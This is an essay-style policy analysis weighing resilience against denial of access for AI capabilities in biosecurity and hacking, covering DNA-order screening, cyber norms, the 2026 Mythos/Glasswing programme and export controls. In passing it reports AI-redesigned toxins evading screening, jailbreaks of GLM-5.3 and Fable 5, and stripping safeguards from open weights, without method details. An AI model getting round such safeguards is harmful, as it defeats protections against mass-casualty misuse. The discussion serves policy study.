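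In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main evidence is the history of the internet. Early worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with rewards for reporting flaws, automated testing and better updates, and governments did not have to restrict who could own a computer.

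Automated tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been free to download for years. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Their argument is persuasive for browsers and phones, whose makers update them constantly. It is less reassuring for schools, hospitals and power grids, which Kapoor and Narayanan agree are poorly defended and will need public money.

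### Screening orders for DNA

An AI model can explain how to make a virus but cannot supply its genetic material. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which build it chemically from a sequence the customer sends. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. Governments may therefore be able to control access to DNA through these companies, even if everyone has the AI model.

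A company that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines close matches. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason for the order, so a university vaccine laboratory may receive a sequence that the company would refuse to sell to an unknown buyer.

Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences is easier than recognising a gun part in a 3D-printing file, because a known virus has a known sequence. But a buyer can split an order among several companies, ask for pieces too short to trigger a check, or buy a small machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could also redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most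 likely to work.

Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 American framework, issued under President Biden's executive order on AI, required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

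As with other export and supply controls, buyers can look for the least careful supplier, so DNA screening works much better if every major producer does it. Screening has a lasting advantage over limits on computing, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given AI capability but not the amount of DNA in a given virus.

### Rules of conduct and security standards

Hacking requires no ingredient comparable to nuclear material, since an attacker needs little beyond a computer and a connection. Governments can instead agree not to carry out certain attacks. In July 2015, a UN expert group that included Americans, Russians and Chinese adopted voluntary norms. One was that states should not breach international law by hacking to intentionally damage critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later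 charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Governments can set rules for how software is used without finding out who has which software, but someone still has to identify the attacker after an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI may make this harder. The rules also do little to restrain terrorists, who have not agreed to follow them.

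Security standards depend less on an attacker's restraint than treaties do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs, all of which help even when a particular flaw remains unfixed. A government can require its own hospitals and power companies to adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 goes further by requiring manufacturers to supply security updates for as long as they support a product.

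### The case for denying dangerous AI to terrorists

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They would let technologies spread freely if these help defenders more than attackers. They would restrict technologies that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe, including AI that can design pathogens or attack critical infrastructure.

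Their main reason is that defence is slow. An engineered virus spreads while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave known flaws unpatched for years, because the equipment has to run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. Replacing large transformers burned out in an attack can also take years. Defenders have to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one and a single successful attack could kill millions.

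Hendrycks and colleagues propose three layers of control:

- **Chips.** Sellers of advanced AI chips would need licences that name the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres, and chips could require regular authorisation to keep working.
- **Information.** Companies would guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. The plan does not try to keep out the most capable states, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider unrealistic. Attempting it could also drive away the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies.
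- **Models.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and check the identity of people who need sensitive help, such as virologists.

They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology. This seems the most promising part of the plan. Only a few companies publish the leading open-weight models, so an agreement binding them could lengthen the delay considerably. China has as much reason as the United States to fear an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Even a few extra years would be valuable if vaccines and disease monitoring took that long to build.

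### How long defenders had a head start in 2026

Hacking was the first large test of how long access can be denied. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. The company gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It added roughly 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

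The public got a restricted version nine weeks after the first defenders did, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June. Anthropic explained at the launch that this version, Claude Fable 5, passes some risky questions to a weaker model. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages and reserved the strongest security functions for vetted defenders, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

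In July, open-weight models were still well behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model, scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2 for the leading American models. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for its new GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks later.

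Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's analysis of 29 September, that comparable models "have now arrived". The head start had therefore lasted roughly five months. Anthropic had expected many other companies to catch up within six to 12 months, so at least one did so sooner than expected. The best closed models still had an advantage. In a six-hour test by Z.ai, the newer Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

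Defenders never had a complete monopoly on AI that can find software flaws. In April the security company AISLE found that small open models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE gave the models the relevant pieces of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program.

Safeguards did little to extend the delay. Fasano and colleagues got round GLM-5.3's protections in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison. Even much better safeguards might not have lasted, because users with the weights can often strip them out cheaply. On hacking, the evidence favours Toner's view that denying access delays the spread of capabilities by months. An agreement among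 the few developers of leading open models might delay it longer, but nobody has tried one.

### What defenders fixed

The number of flaws defenders repaired depended heavily on who maintained the software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

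Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, fared worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, partly because the normal 90-day period for fixing a flaw had not ended. But each serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company had not released enough detail for others to judge its results.

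The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger then listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Over the previous eight weeks, it had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes.

Those figures probably make the programme look worse than it was. The ledger appears to leave out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own code, and many of its entries are minor or unconfirmed. VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which also suggests that the ledger misses some repairs. Still, AI has clearly made finding flaws much faster than fixing them, which is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about slow repairs.

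Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In a test that Axios reported, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A hospital that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks.

Yet of the 442 flaws, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. After "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for such an expensive adjustment. The disruption had so far mostly affected companies with large digital products, not public infrastructure. That was encouraging,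 but two months after GLM-5.3's release it was too early to settle the question.

Success in software would also be weak evidence that the same approach would work against pathogens, because vaccines take much longer to deploy than software fixes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have a stronger case for restricting expert virology models than for restricting models that hack.

### How much surveillance denial would need

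The controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would at first fall mainly on chip sellers and data centres. To keep a fixed level of capability from spreading, they would have to cover smaller and smaller computers as training became cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments would have to restrict open-weight models as well as chips, and perhaps online access to closed models, and might end up deciding which research people could publish. They ask supporters of denying access to say where they would stop.

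The American government tried to restrict encryption software through export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually backed down, partly because of court rulings, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison has limits, since encryption could not help anyone start a pandemic, but it shows that controls on software can weaken ordinary security as well as hinder crime.

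Export controls can be blunt. In June 2026, after an Amazon researcher found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, including defenders.

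The department eased the 12 June order for some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls were a poor fit because they cover goods and information that cross a border, whereas these models' weights stayed in the United States and customers abroad used them over the internet.

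Resilience also requires some surveillance. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have to identify their customers, and disease monitoring means collecting health data. But these checks apply to particular purchases and illnesses, and an order for part of a dangerous virus is a much better reason to question someone than owning a powerful computer.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help briefly. They think governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with a single order. A modest first step would be to pay more people to maintain open-source software, since maintainers' lack of time limited repairs in 2026 more than a shortage of known flaws did.
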